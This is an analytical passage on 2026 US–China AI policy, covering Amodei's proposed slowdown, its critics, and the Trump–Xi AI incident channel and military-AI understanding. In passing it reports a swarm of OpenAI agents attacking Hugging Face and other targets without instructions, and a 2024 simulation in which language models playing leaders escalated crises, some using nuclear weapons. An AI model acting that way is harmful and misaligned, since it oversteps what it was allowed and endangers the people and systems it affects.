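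The Cold War record suggests that a lead in AI is useful in negotiations if it gives the leading country something to offer. For example, the United States could offer to sell China more chips in return for inspections. A lead that China expected to become decisive would be more likely to make it stall, hide its work or attack. Aschenbrenner's answer was that an agreement between equals would be unstable because a country that broke it could pull ahead very quickly. A hundred secret missiles would have made little difference in 1972, but a secret programme of self-improving AI might make an enormous one. His argument is much stronger if superintelligence can overcome nuclear deterrence.

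### Amodei's plan to slow down

Amodei called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published that September. He gave two reasons. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without instructions to do so. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan has three steps:

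1. Companies give outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of employees, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

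Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. But according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he also argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. If the American lead is four to eight months, it doesn't allow even one extra year. The plan therefore depends on China more than the order of its steps suggests.

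Critics attacked Amodei's slowdown plan from both sides. Leavy (2026) argued in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that it would delay American superintelligence and undermine American open models, because nobody can recall a model that anyone may download. China already leads in open models, and Leavy reported that people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. The harm to American open models would be serious if the rules covered all of them, but much smaller if the rules covered only the most capable. Leavy's objection about superintelligence is weaker, since Amodei would limit the slowdown to the size of the American lead.

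Bauschard, by contrast, thinks Amodei exaggerates what a Chinese lead would mean. A better model does not by itself build drones or train soldiers, and an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that China might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether companies should regulate themselves at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that applied to every company could help Anthropic keep its lead.

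In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed an American law that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He rejected a complete pause and restated the third step as coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". The Cold War shows that a government can do both, since CoCom's export controls continued throughout the SALT talks. But SALT was not about computers, whereas chips would be central to any agreement on AI. China is unlikely to accept inspections of its chips without asking for access to better ones.

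### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no agreement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people should retain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. More regular contact followed Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. The White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

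The White House said China had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence" (SI), but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) described the same agreement using only "artificial intelligence". The difference could matter if an official has to decide whether the agreement covers an accident with an ordinary model. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

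Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. The hotline is worth copying because it requires no inspections and could stop one government from mistaking a runaway model for a deliberate cyberattack. But it works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A government might also hesitate to report an accident that revealed what its models could do.

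Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the summit, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

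The main result was an understanding about military AI, which Bessent described on television the next day. He gave two versions of it, both reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). One requires people to take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would seem to rule out drones that choose their own targets. The other bars AI from acting alone in "major military actions", which might allow such drones. Voice of America did not find the understanding in any written statement released after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how it would work.

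There are good reasons to want a rule that keeps people in charge. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and in rare cases some used nuclear weapons. But such a promise is among the hardest to verify, since a software update could remove human control overnight. Rendall and colleagues note that the Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system to help launch its missiles if its leaders were killed, and they think automation may again tempt a country that is falling behind.

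Trump and Xi did not agree to any limits on chips, data centres or training in Shenzhen. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. The American government had tightened its chip rules that week. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle the future of their tariff truce.
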